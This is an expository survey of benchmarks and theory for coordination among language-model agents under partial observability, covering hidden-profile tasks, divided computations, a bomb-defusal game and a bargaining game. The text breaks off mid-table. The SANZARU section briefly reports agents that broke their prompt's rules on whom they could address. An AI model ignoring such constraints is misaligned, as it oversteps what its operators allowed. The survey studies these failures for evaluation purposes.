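# Evaluating coordination and execution by language-model agents under partial observability

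## What talking well and acting together each require

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that gives it observations and turns its text into actions, such as a move in a game, a command to a simulated robot or an entry in a shared calendar. Developers now assign several agents to one task, and each agent often has information the others lack. Researchers can evaluate these teams by reading the agents' messages to one another or by checking what the team got done. The two methods often give different results. A team may exchange clear, well-argued messages but leave the task unfinished, or finish it even though the messages did not help.

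A small invented example illustrates most of the problem. Agents A and B stand in front of two doors, one safe and one that sets off an alarm. Only A can see which is which. The doors are so heavy that both agents must push the same door at the same moment to open it. A can send B a message before they push.

The agents face *partial observability*, meaning each sees only part of the state that decides whether the team succeeds. B does not know which door is safe. A knows, but cannot see which door B is about to choose, which matters just as much. *Coordination* means choosing actions that fit together and so produce a better joint result than uncoordinated choices would. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, treat coordination as dependence between activities. They sort the tasks in ALEM, their survival game for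 teams of agents, by how much time may pass between the dependent actions. An agent may gather wood that a teammate needs much later, or start a mining job that a teammate must finish within a short window. In the two-door case, no time may pass between the dependent actions.

A's message is *cheap talk*, a game theory term for messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff and don't commit anyone to an action. A can write "left" and then push right. *Persuasion* is using a message to change what a listener believes or chooses, whether or not the message is true or useful. A false report that changes B's belief is therefore still persuasion. If B already planned to push left and was sure of that choice, A's message did not persuade it. *Common ground* is what the agents know and know that they share, to the extent the task requires. B's learning that the left door is safe is not enough to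 establish it. If A cannot tell whether its message arrived, A has a reason to hesitate, and B, suspecting that A is unsure, also has a reason to hesitate.

*Execution* is carrying out the actions a plan calls for, as the environment records them, so the agents' own account of events doesn't count toward the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

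### The formal model

Theorists describe situations like the two doors as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the two-agent version that Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set out in 2002, it has these parts:

- a finite set of states *S* with a fixed starting state (here, a start from which chance makes either the left or the right door safe);
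- a set of actions for each agent, *A*₁ and *A*₂ (push left, push right);
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′), the chance that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agents take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂;
- a set of private observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, with a table *O* of their probabilities (A's observation names the safe door, B's is blank);
- one reward *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*′) for the whole team (1 if both push the safe door, otherwise 0);
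- a horizon *T*, the number of steps.

An agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have had. A joint policy consists of one such rule for each agent, and its value is the team's expected total reward. B's rule can use only B's observations. In the door case, B's observation is always blank, so without messages B can do no better than guess a door, and the team succeeds half the time. The *joint optimum*, the highest total reward the team could reach with all its information pooled, is 1. A can raise the team's expected reward to 1 with a single truthful word, provided that B acts on it.

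Bernstein and colleagues' model has no separate step for messages, but *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds one. Each agent observes, sends a message, updates its beliefs using the messages it receives, and then acts. Messages never change the world directly and never earn reward, so they have value only through their effect on later actions.

The shared reward is a strong assumption because it leaves an agent no motive to mislead its partner. When agents have individual rewards, the corresponding model is a partially observable stochastic game. Tessera and colleagues use this model for ALEM, where rewards are individual by default.

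### Why planning apart is hard, and what free messages change

Bernstein and colleagues studied the difficulty of finding the best joint policy by posing a yes-or-no question: given a Dec-POMDP and a number *K*, does some joint policy have an expected total reward of at least *K*? They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a machine that always guessed correctly could write down a solution and check it in exponential time, meaning time that grows like 2 raised to some power of the length of the problem's description. "Complete" means that the problem is in NEXP and is as hard as any other problem in it. Some problems in NEXP have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. If a widely believed conjecture holds, its worst cases need more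 than exponential time.

A single agent with a partial view has an easier problem, which a computer can solve in a modest (polynomial) amount of memory. The agent can work out its best action for one observation history at a time, using the probabilities it assigns to the states. An agent with a partner can't treat each history separately, because its best action depends on what the partner would do after every history the partner might have had. This difference does not come from the number of policies available to an agent. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 observation histories and so has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, whether or not it has a partner.

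The proof is based on a coordination puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid and tells each agent only its own square. Each agent must name a tile for its square, and the team loses if the tiles break the rules, for instance by clashing where the squares are neighbours. To guarantee that they never lose, both agents must answer from the same complete, consistent tiling of the grid. A few digits are enough to specify a grid so large that finding such a tiling requires an enormous search.

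The theorem concerns exact optimality in the worst case, so it does not by itself show that a particular benchmark is difficult. The two-door problem is also a Dec-POMDP, and anyone can solve it in a moment. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies several restricted kinds of problem that are easier, some of them solvable in polynomial time.

Communication makes the general problem much easier if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe proved that in this case, if a message can carry a whole observation, reporting everything truthfully at every step does at least as well as any other way of communicating, including silence and lying. The team can then plan as a single agent with everyone's observations, so the problem is only as hard as the single-agent one. If the pooled observations also reveal the exact state,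 it can be solved in polynomial time. The result assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error, that all the agents know this, and that they remember everything. When messages do carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as the general problem because, as Goldman and Zilberstein point out, the penalty may be so high that communicating is hardly ever worthwhile.

These proofs also assume that a planner works out both agents' policies before the run, and Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents can share information fully at that stage. Once the policies are fixed, the agents have only observations left to send. Language-model agents usually lack such a plan. They more often start from a prompt and improvise, so they have to use messages to agree on what to do as well as to report what they observe. For example, suppose both agents read a sign saying that both doors are safe.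 They have no information left to share, but they still fail if one pushes the left door and the other pushes the right.

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) starts from the theory but reports a result that the theory would not predict. Two simulated household robots, each run by its own copy of a language model, began in different rooms with separate maps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model well behind the 2026 frontier, and a prompt to message sparingly, dialogue almost eliminated conflicts, in which both robots chose the same action on the same object. These fell from 94% to 1.5% of joint decisions. But the success rate also fell, from 71% for silent teams to 53%, and to 41% when messages no longer used up a turn. Success also fell with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large when the robots could talk.

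The exact success rates deserve some caution because the unrounded figures, 0.706 for the silent teams and 0.529 for the talking teams, don't correspond to whole numbers of successes in the 80 episodes the comparison is supposed to cover. The talking teams probably did worse because between 60% and 69% of the objects their messages mentioned were ones neither robot had seen yet, and this explanation is easier to accept than the exact rates. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem covers truthful reports of actual observations, so it doesn't apply to messages about unseen objects, even when communication is free.

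### From a convinced listener to an open door

The distance between persuading and succeeding is easiest to see in numbers. The following ones are invented for illustration. Say that B believes A's message with probability 0.9. Given that B believes it, B pushes the door A named with probability 0.8; otherwise B gets distracted and pushes nothing. Given all that, A pushes the same door on time with probability 0.9. Then

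P(plan carried out) = P(B believes) × P(B acts | B believes) × P(A acts | B believes and acts) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

The agents carry out the plan 65% of the time, although A convinced 90% of listeners. The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each is conditional on the steps before it. A B that always acted on its beliefs would raise the figure to 81%, while a perfectly convincing A would raise it only to 72%. The last two factors are close to what researchers call *message-action consistency*, which is how often an agent's later actions match what it announced or agreed to. The first factor is harder to observe, because experimenters have to infer a language model's belief from its answers to questions or its actions.

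A team can also succeed by luck. Suppose B picks a door at random in the tenth of cases where it does not believe the message. It picks the safe one half the time, and A joins in with probability 0.9, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. The door now opens in about 69% of runs. But if A sent nothing and B always guessed, the door would still open in 45% of them. The message therefore adds only about 24 percentage points, and measuring that contribution requires runs in which the agents may not talk, the *no-talk baseline*. Two other comparison runs will matter later. In the *oracle baseline*, a single agent receives all the information and solves the task alone. In the *full-transparency condition*, each agent gets the other's private information before they talk.

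Persuasion and success can therefore combine in four ways. In each case below A's message names the left door.

| | The team succeeds | The team fails |
|---|---|---|
| B is persuaded | The left door is safe; both push it and it opens. | A has misread the sign; both push the left door and the alarm goes off. |
| B is not persuaded | B ignores the message but happens to pick the left door, which is safe; A pushes it too. | B suspects a trick and pushes right while A pushes left; neither door moves. |

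Readers of transcripts will most easily miss the failure that follows successful persuasion. In the table's example, the agents agree on a plan and execute it flawlessly, but the plan rests on a false report. The same failure can happen with a true report if A pushes too late. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe an episode with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which both robots wrongly came to believe they had completed a task, and the task score fell to zero. The opposite case, success without persuasion, is also misleading because a score based on the door alone credits the conversation for a guess.

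### Teams, harnesses and judges

A score also depends on who is in the team. In *self-play* the teammates are copies of one model or policy, and in *cross-play* they are different ones. Copies may coordinate without communicating because they share habits. For example, if both doors are safe and a model tends to pick the left of two equal options, two copies will meet at the left door, but a different partner may choose the right one. In first experiments with mixed teams in ALEM, Tessera and colleagues found that combining models improved progress on the game's ordinary tasks but lowered the coordination reward, compared with single-model teams.

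The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its observations, memory, message channel and tools. In ALEM, it gives each agent the rules, its last eight observations and actions, its teammates' messages and a private scratchpad, and it builds a new prompt at every step. These choices can change a score substantially, so a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the model. On ALEM's hardest setting, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-it earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward when the prompt explained only the underlying game, and 8.8% when it also explained the coordination rules and marked the relevant targets during play.

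Software can check whether the door opened, but judging whether A's message was clear or B's doubt reasonable takes interpretation. Evaluators often give that job to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades transcripts against a list of questions. Anthropic says such graders are flexible and capture nuance, but warns that their verdicts can vary between runs and that evaluators need to calibrate them against human graders. Simple rules can also miss things. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür counted mentions of objects by matching the simulator's exact names. When messages were free, this caught only about 15% of the references that an LLM judge found in a sample of the same dialogue, because the agents had started to describe objects in ordinary prose.

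## Tasks that divide the information among agents

A designer can split the facts of a task among agents so that no agent can solve it from its own share, and can set the right answer beforehand so that software can check it without a judge. The designer can also control how much the agents need to exchange, from a single word in the two-door example to long tables of numbers. A team can fail either because its messages leave out a necessary fact or because its agents receive every fact and draw the wrong conclusion.

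### Hidden profiles

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden profile*, a task for studying how groups pool what their members know. Every member gets the same set of facts, which favour an inferior option. Each member also gets some facts that nobody else has, and the group can identify the better option only by combining them.

Human groups do poorly at pooling information that is divided among their members. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise the research, including a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talk much more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member has. This is partly because more people can bring up a shared fact. If each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30%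 for a fact known to only one.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. All four read that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also read that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so it looks like the worst choice. Each agent then gets one more fact:

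- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- Agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which villagers can still reach by the driveway. If only agents 1 and 2 speak, the group will probably choose East Town, which is the wrong answer.

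HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li, Naito and Shirado designed three, adapted five from studies of people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. These checks make it likely that a group needs to talk and that it could succeed if it pooled all its facts.

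Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups with the facts divided among their agents reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. Accuracy is the share of agents that voted for the right option. Gemini-2.5-Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, but a single Gemini-2.5-Pro agent with all the facts scored 98.1%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy.

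Groups of four people did three of the same tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap for people and a little under a third of it for the model. The conditions differed, though, because the people had a 15-minute chat and the model was instructed to keep each message to one or two sentences.

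### Getting the facts into the open

Li, Naito and Shirado reran 18 of the tasks to find out whether the models failed at sharing facts or at combining them. This time they automatically added all of each agent's information to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so both models could evidently combine the facts once they had them.

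Instructions helped less than forced disclosure. On the three hand-made tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 20.0% with a prompt that only encouraged cooperation, 36.7% when the prompt explained that agents might have different information, and 46.7% when it told them to share all their information.

Agents did better with a short procedure. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence and remaining doubts before voting. On the set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% with this procedure and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 72.7%, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

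The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Gemini-2.5-Flash's starting score was 17.3% on the 18 tasks but 55.0% on the full benchmark, even though 15 of the 18 were randomly sampled from that benchmark. The sample is unlikely to be this much harder by chance, so the runs may have differed in some other way. If the starting score were 55.0%, the procedure's benefit for this model would be about 18 percentage points instead of 55.

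Giving agents more time to talk has not reliably helped. On the three hand-made tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Li, Naito and Shirado suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. That is plausible, but the standard errors range from 3 to 10 percentage points, so the drop after fifteen rounds could be noise. Even with fifteen or twenty rounds, the groups scored far below the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached with all the facts.

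Instructing one of four agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Discussion rules tuned on one model could easily make another model perform worse.

### When agents can see what is missing

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gives two agents a puzzle in which each can see which details it is missing, whereas agents in HiddenBench have no sign that their teammates know anything different. Alice sees the position and shape of every piece, Bob sees the shape and colour, and the missing details are marked as unknown. If Alice reports a star in position 3 and Bob reports that the star is red, both can enter a red star in position 3.

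Without messages, each agent faces 120 possible arrangements of a five-piece puzzle. If both send everything they know, they can finish in two turns. Cadet and colleagues allowed two turns per piece, enough for agents to finish even if they send one piece at a time and make a few mistakes.

GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 solved all 30 of the five-piece puzzles, usually by sending all their information at once and finishing in two turns. Most other models sent one piece of information at a time. GPT-4o, one of these, solved 43.3% of the puzzles without feedback. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2-11B solved none and tended to ignore their partner's messages. When both agents learned after each turn whose half was complete, GPT-4o solved 80.0% of five-piece puzzles but only 16.7% of twenty-piece ones, even though the turn limit grew with puzzle size.

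Extra feedback sometimes lowered performance. Claude-3.5 solved 66.7% of five-piece puzzles with no feedback and 83.3% when it was told whether each agent's half was complete. When it was also told which positions were wrong in both halves, it solved 36.7%. Cadet and colleagues attribute this drop to information overload, since Alice cannot see Bob's board and so cannot use a list of its errors.

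GPT-5 had a perfect score here, but on HiddenBench, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower than when it had all the facts. The reasoning settings and message limits differed, so the comparison can't establish a cause. It fits the idea that models share information well when they can see from a blank entry what to ask for, but poorly when they have to suspect that a teammate knows something new.

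### Dividing a computation

Matching shapes takes little reasoning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, made the reasoning harder by giving teams 30 algorithmic tasks. For each task, a program generates random data, computes the exact answer and deals the data out in equal shares to between 2 and 100 agents. Every agent must submit the complete answer. The tasks fall into three levels of ten, according to the pattern of communication that the best method needs:

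- In *aggregation* tasks, each agent reduces its share to a short result and one agent collects the results. To find the largest of 1,000 numbers, ten agents with 100 numbers each need only report their own largest.
- In *mesh network* tasks, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. To compute a running total, for example, the third agent needs the sum of the first two shares, which its neighbour can pass along.
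- In *global shuffle* tasks, any agent's result may depend on any other agent's data. Sorting is the standard case, because the smallest number could be anywhere. The amount of communication can grow with the square of the number of agents.

Three open-weight models were tested with direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 62.0% on aggregation tasks to 35.1% on mesh tasks and 11.7% on global shuffle tasks. With 50 or more agents, it never succeeded at a global shuffle.

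The oracle baseline, in which one agent has all the data, shows how much of this is due to teamwork. On global-shuffle tasks with two agents' worth of data, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80.0% of the time alone and 41.0% as a pair. Liu and colleagues express the loss as a fraction of the solo rate, here 1 − 41/80, or about 49%. With 50 agents' worth of data, the solo rate was 26.7% and the team rate was zero. Large teams fail partly because of coordination and partly because the data grow with the team, which makes the problem much harder even for a lone agent.

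Liu and colleagues also checked the logs of about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful, to see what agents had received. In 37.2% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough teammates. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 teammates. In 28.6% of the runs, agents had received all the data but computed the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. In 29.9%, agents submitted answers that disagreed. These groups can overlap.

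Liu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is reasoning about the information, not communication. The logs only partly support this. The 28.6% figure is good evidence that having the facts isn't enough, but the most common problem was that agents stopped before they had them. It is fair to call that a reasoning error, since the agent misjudged whether it knew enough, but better arithmetic wouldn't fix it.

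Liu and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. On aggregation tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% on partial credit but only 62.0% on exact answers, which they take to mean that the agents held nearly all the information. On these tasks, any answer within a set tolerance of the correct one earns partial credit, so an agent could miss a few reports and still receive it.

The teams often found a sensible communication pattern without instructions. In one set of runs with 20 agents looking for the largest number, nearly all messages went to a single agent, which is close to the best arrangement. But on global-shuffle tasks, relying on a single agent in this way lowered success, apparently because that agent could not process so much data.

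### Agreeing on one decision

Unlike sorting, which has one right answer, many practical decisions have better and worse answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed three such tasks, with 60 instances each, in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*. In the first, two agents choose a menu. Each sees part of the numerical data on ingredients and guests' preferences, and together they see all of it. In the second, the agents get written descriptions of the guests' tastes, which may overlap or leave things out, so even the pooled descriptions may not identify the best menu. In the third, a leader and two workers divide up ten jobs. Each agent sees only its own resources and part of the shared ones, and the leader makes the final decision.

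A team's score is its reward as a percentage of the highest possible reward, which software with the full data can compute. A decision that breaks a constraint scores zero. Teams had at most six rounds to agree, and all agents in a team were copies of one model. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal thinking but still prompted them to write out some reasoning.

Without tools, teams of GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6 on the numerical menus, 56.0 on the menus with written descriptions and 80.3 on the job allocation. A single GPT-5.1 agent with all the observations scored 96.7, 90.7 and 91.7 on the same tasks. On the menus with written descriptions, the teams lost most of their points by agreeing on menus that broke the rules. Only 60% of their menus were valid, and the valid ones averaged about 93 (56.0 divided by 0.6).

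Wang and colleagues also ran the job allocation under the full-transparency condition. (They call this run the "oracle" and the single informed agent the "centralised baseline".) The scores without tools were:

| Model | Divided information, discussion | Full information, one agent | Full information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
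| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Dividing the information lowered scores by about 15 points for GPT-5.1 and 34 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (the difference between the first and last columns). The difference between the last two columns is the benefit of discussion when every agent has all the facts. This benefit was 21 points for GLM-4.7, whose teams matched the informed single agent even when their information was divided. From reading some of the cases, Wang and colleagues conclude that discussion gives agents a chance to notice and correct errors. The score of a single informed agent that answers once is therefore not always an upper limit for a team.

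Better calculation did not always help either. Wang and colleagues offered the agents a solver that computes the best decision from an agent's current estimate of the situation. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2's job-allocation score rose from 53.5 to 80.6. GPT-5.1's fell from 80.3 to 76.1, even though the solver's final proposals would have averaged 96.7. GPT-5.1 never adopted the final proposal exactly. In the cases Wang and colleagues inspected, models tended to redo the calculation and choose something else.

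### Agents with different senses

In the tasks so far, a message reaches anyone the sender chooses. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, removed that convenience with a bomb-defusal game for three agents. "Deaf" sees the bomb but cannot hear. "Mute" has the manual, which gives the safe wire, but can communicate only by gesture. "Blind" can cut wires but cannot see the bomb or anyone's gestures. The usual solution has four steps:

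1. Deaf describes the bomb aloud to Mute.
2. Mute looks up the wire and signals it to Deaf with hand symbols.
3. Deaf says the answer aloud to Blind.
4. Blind cuts the wire.

The 42 hand symbols have no set meaning, so the agents have to agree on what they mean before Mute can report anything. Some variants are harder. For example, a light may change colour each round, so the team must plan for its colour at the moment of the cut.

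Seven models played 216 games each, with success rates from 86.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 20.4% for Qwen-3.8-Flash. This ranking is a poor guide to which models coordinate best, because Li, An and Du turned thinking off for three models to save money, including the two at the bottom. When they turned it on for Qwen-3.8-Flash with a cap of 4,096 tokens, its success rate rose to 30.6%. Without a cap it reached 59.7%, which would have put the model third.

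A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent with every view, the manual and the cutters defused 90% of the bombs, while a team of three copies that split these among themselves defused 41%. The gap depended on the puzzle. In the easier versions with a light that kept changing colour, the solo agent always succeeded and the team succeeded 27.8% of the time. In the easier versions that required agents to remember an earlier sequence of flashes, both succeeded 44.4% of the time, so memory was the obstacle there.

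Hints did not improve the same model's teamwork. Its success rate was 40.7% both without hints and with vague ones. More explicit hints lowered it to 30.1%, and a step-by-step playbook lowered it to 20.8%. With the playbook, the teams became more careful but too slow. Wrong actions fell from 62 to 37, but games lost by running out of rounds rose from 66 to 134. Other models might respond differently.

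Li, An and Du attribute about 60% of the 771 lost games to communication, 25% to reasoning and the rest to execution. Most of the execution failures involved agents that had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation. Three copies of a language model classified the losses, and a person reviewed only the games that were sent to another model for a decision. The copies agreed well, but copies can share a mistake. The simulator's records are firmer evidence that an agent spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind in 19% of lost games and 11% of won ones, although its prompt ruled this out.

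Some teams found inventive ways to communicate. In one game Mute spelled out three colours in Morse code, using 50 hand symbols, and Deaf understood without any prior agreement. The two agents were copies of one model and both already knew Morse from training. In another game Mute told Blind a number by repeating a symbol that many times, since Blind receives one blank for each gesture.

### Steering the discussion and training the agents

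If changing a team's conversation improves its decisions without giving it new facts, the original conversation was probably part of the problem. Consilience, a system by Babu and colleagues, changes the conversation as it goes. After each message, every agent reports how probable it thinks each option is. A controller uses these reports to measure uncertainty and disagreement, and estimates whether the last message added evidence or repeated what the group already knew. It then chooses the next move. For example, if the agents are confident but have heard little new evidence, it asks one of them to challenge the leading option. If the discussion has become repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

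The system also simulates the results of each proposed move and its alternatives. The *regret* of a move is how much worse its simulated result is than the best alternative's. Babu and colleagues set a limit on regret using earlier discussions. With 99 earlier discussions and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest regret among them, and a new discussion of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of staying within it. The system replaces moves whose regret exceeds the limit with better ones. The guarantee applies to a score based on things like disagreement and repetition, so it does not guarantee a correct decision.

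Babu and colleagues report that Consilience led to better decisions than fixed turn-taking on HiddenBench-style tasks across 12 models. Teams using it sometimes also outperformed agents that had all the evidence from the start. This agrees with the forced-disclosure result. In both cases the teams had the facts all along, and their decisions depended a good deal on who spoke and what they had to talk about.

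Training can teach agents to share without a controller. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, used a simple task in which agents see different parts of a table of ratings and must find the option with the highest total. Because the table is so simple, software can calculate how probable the right option is, given what an agent knows. The value of a message is the drop in

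Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(right option | what agent *i* knows).

For example, if a message raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, it is worth one bit per listener, or two bits in total. Repeating a known rating is worth nothing. A report earns this reward only if it is true and the speaker had grounds for it, so inventing a helpful number earns no reward. The reward for a question depends on how much a truthful answer would help. Agents receive separate rewards for using what they have heard.

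Chen and colleagues trained three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) this way. All three improved on seven kinds of task they had not trained on, including HiddenBench and SILO-BENCH. The habit of sharing therefore seems to carry over from rating tables to ordinary language, at least in small models.

*s³* (Jha, Faria et al., 2026) rewards only the team's result, not individual messages. In one of its tasks, each agent gets a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full sorted list. The task gets harder quickly as teams grow. If each number independently reaches a given agent correctly with probability *q*, that agent has the complete list with probability *q*ᴺ⁻¹ in a team of *N*. With *q* = 0.9, this is 73% for 4 agents and 21% for 16. To keep it at 73% with 16 agents, *q* would have to rise to about 0.98.

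Jha and colleagues trained teams of four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The prompt already explained the task and gave examples of how to send and read messages, so training had to make the agents follow the procedure reliably. A successful team earned a reward between 0.75 and 1, with more for using fewer tokens, and a failed team earned nothing. In teams of eight, the trained agents solved over 25 times as many of these coordination problems as the strongest alternative, though the ratio may partly reflect how rarely the alternative succeeded. Agents that could send messages but were rewarded only for their own success did not learn to coordinate, since they had little to gain from helping a teammate finish the list.

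## Control conditions that show where a team fails

A low team score can have several causes. The agents may reason too poorly to solve the problem even with all the facts, they may lack facts that only a teammate has, or they may know everything and still choose actions that clash. An evaluator can separate these causes by rerunning the task with one thing changed, as Liu and colleagues did when they gave one agent all of a team's data. Four such controls are useful:

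| Control | What changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle baseline | One agent receives all the information and works alone. | If it succeeds, weak individual reasoning does not explain the team's failure. |
| No-talk baseline | The agents act without exchanging messages. | If they do much worse, luck and shared habits do not explain the talking team's success. |
| Full-transparency condition | Each agent gets the other's private information before they talk. | If the team still fails, missing information does not explain the failure. |
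| Scripted partner | A program that makes no mistakes takes over the other agent's part. | If the tested agent still fails, its partner's errors do not explain the failure. |

Each inference assumes that the control changes nothing else, which is hard to arrange in practice.

### A game with private projects and a shared supply

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, ran the oracle, no-talk and full-transparency controls on a single bargaining game. Two agents buy from a common supply, such as 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has its own budget and three private projects, which turn particular mixes of resources into points. A round has four steps:

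1. The agents talk, sending up to five messages each. Each agent also has a scratchpad that its partner cannot read.
2. Both submit their purchases at the same time.
3. If their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply, both score zero. Yao and colleagues call this an overdraw. Otherwise each agent scores points for the projects it can complete.
4. Each agent sees what the other bought, but not what it earned.

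The main experiment had 720 games of four rounds each (2,880 rounds), with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every possible pairing. All three models reasoned privately before each message. In some games, the projects changed every round. In some, one agent lost its memory between rounds, so its partner faced a newcomer each time.

Yao and colleagues also varied how much the agents' interests conflicted, which they measured with the ratio M/C. M is the best joint reward the pair could reach, and C is the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the whole supply to itself.

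For example, suppose two agents share 6 wood. Each has a project that needs 4 wood and earns 50 points, and another that needs 2 wood and earns 20. An agent alone would run both and earn 70, so C is 140. Together the agents still have only 6 wood, which can earn at most 70, so M/C is 0.5. They earn this maximum if one claims 4 wood and the other claims 2. If they split the wood equally, each gets 3, runs only its small project and wastes 1, for a total of 40 points. If both claim 4, their claims exceed the supply and both get nothing.

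The best plan in this example gives one agent 50 points and the other 20. Over several rounds, they could take turns earning the higher score, but the agents in the experiment rarely did. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and it changed every round in only 2.2% of games.

When M/C is 1.0, both agents can earn their individual maximum at once. They may still need to talk, because there can be several good plans, and the agents may clash if they follow different ones. The same problem arises when both doors are safe.

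### What talking added

In this experiment, Yao and colleagues used the oracle control as a filter, keeping only scenarios that every model solved on a single attempt when it had all the information. The models could therefore probably solve these puzzles, but one success does not prove that they could do so reliably. A model that fails a puzzle 20% of the time would still have an 80% chance of passing the test.

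In the no-talk baseline, pairs of copies of one model made their purchases without talking first. The talking pairs were also copies of one model. Efficiency in the table below is the pair's joint reward as a percentage of the joint optimum, with overdrawn rounds counted as zero.

| M/C | Efficiency, no talk | Efficiency, talk | Rounds without overdraw, no talk | Rounds without overdraw, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
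| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Most of the gain came from avoiding overdraws. Dividing efficiency by the share of rounds without an overdraw gives the average efficiency of those rounds. At an M/C of 0.5, that average was about 83% for silent pairs and 91% for talking pairs. Silent agents did fairly well when their purchases fit the supply, but that happened in only about a fifth of rounds.

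The no-talk sample was small, with 32 rounds for each model in each condition, or 192 rounds at each level of M/C. Still, gains of 30 to 46 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the messages caused the whole gain, because every turn of talk also let an agent reason again in its scratchpad. A fairer comparison would have given silent agents the same number of turns to think.

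### When both agents can see everything

Yao and colleagues then put both agents' project details into the prompt before the conversation began. They ran 120 games this way with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and compared them with that pairing's ordinary games.

| Measure | Private projects | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
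| Rounds at the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits that fell short of the optimum | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Stubborn anchoring | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned mental models (LLM judge) | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Abandoned agreements (LLM judge) | 14.8% | 13.8% |

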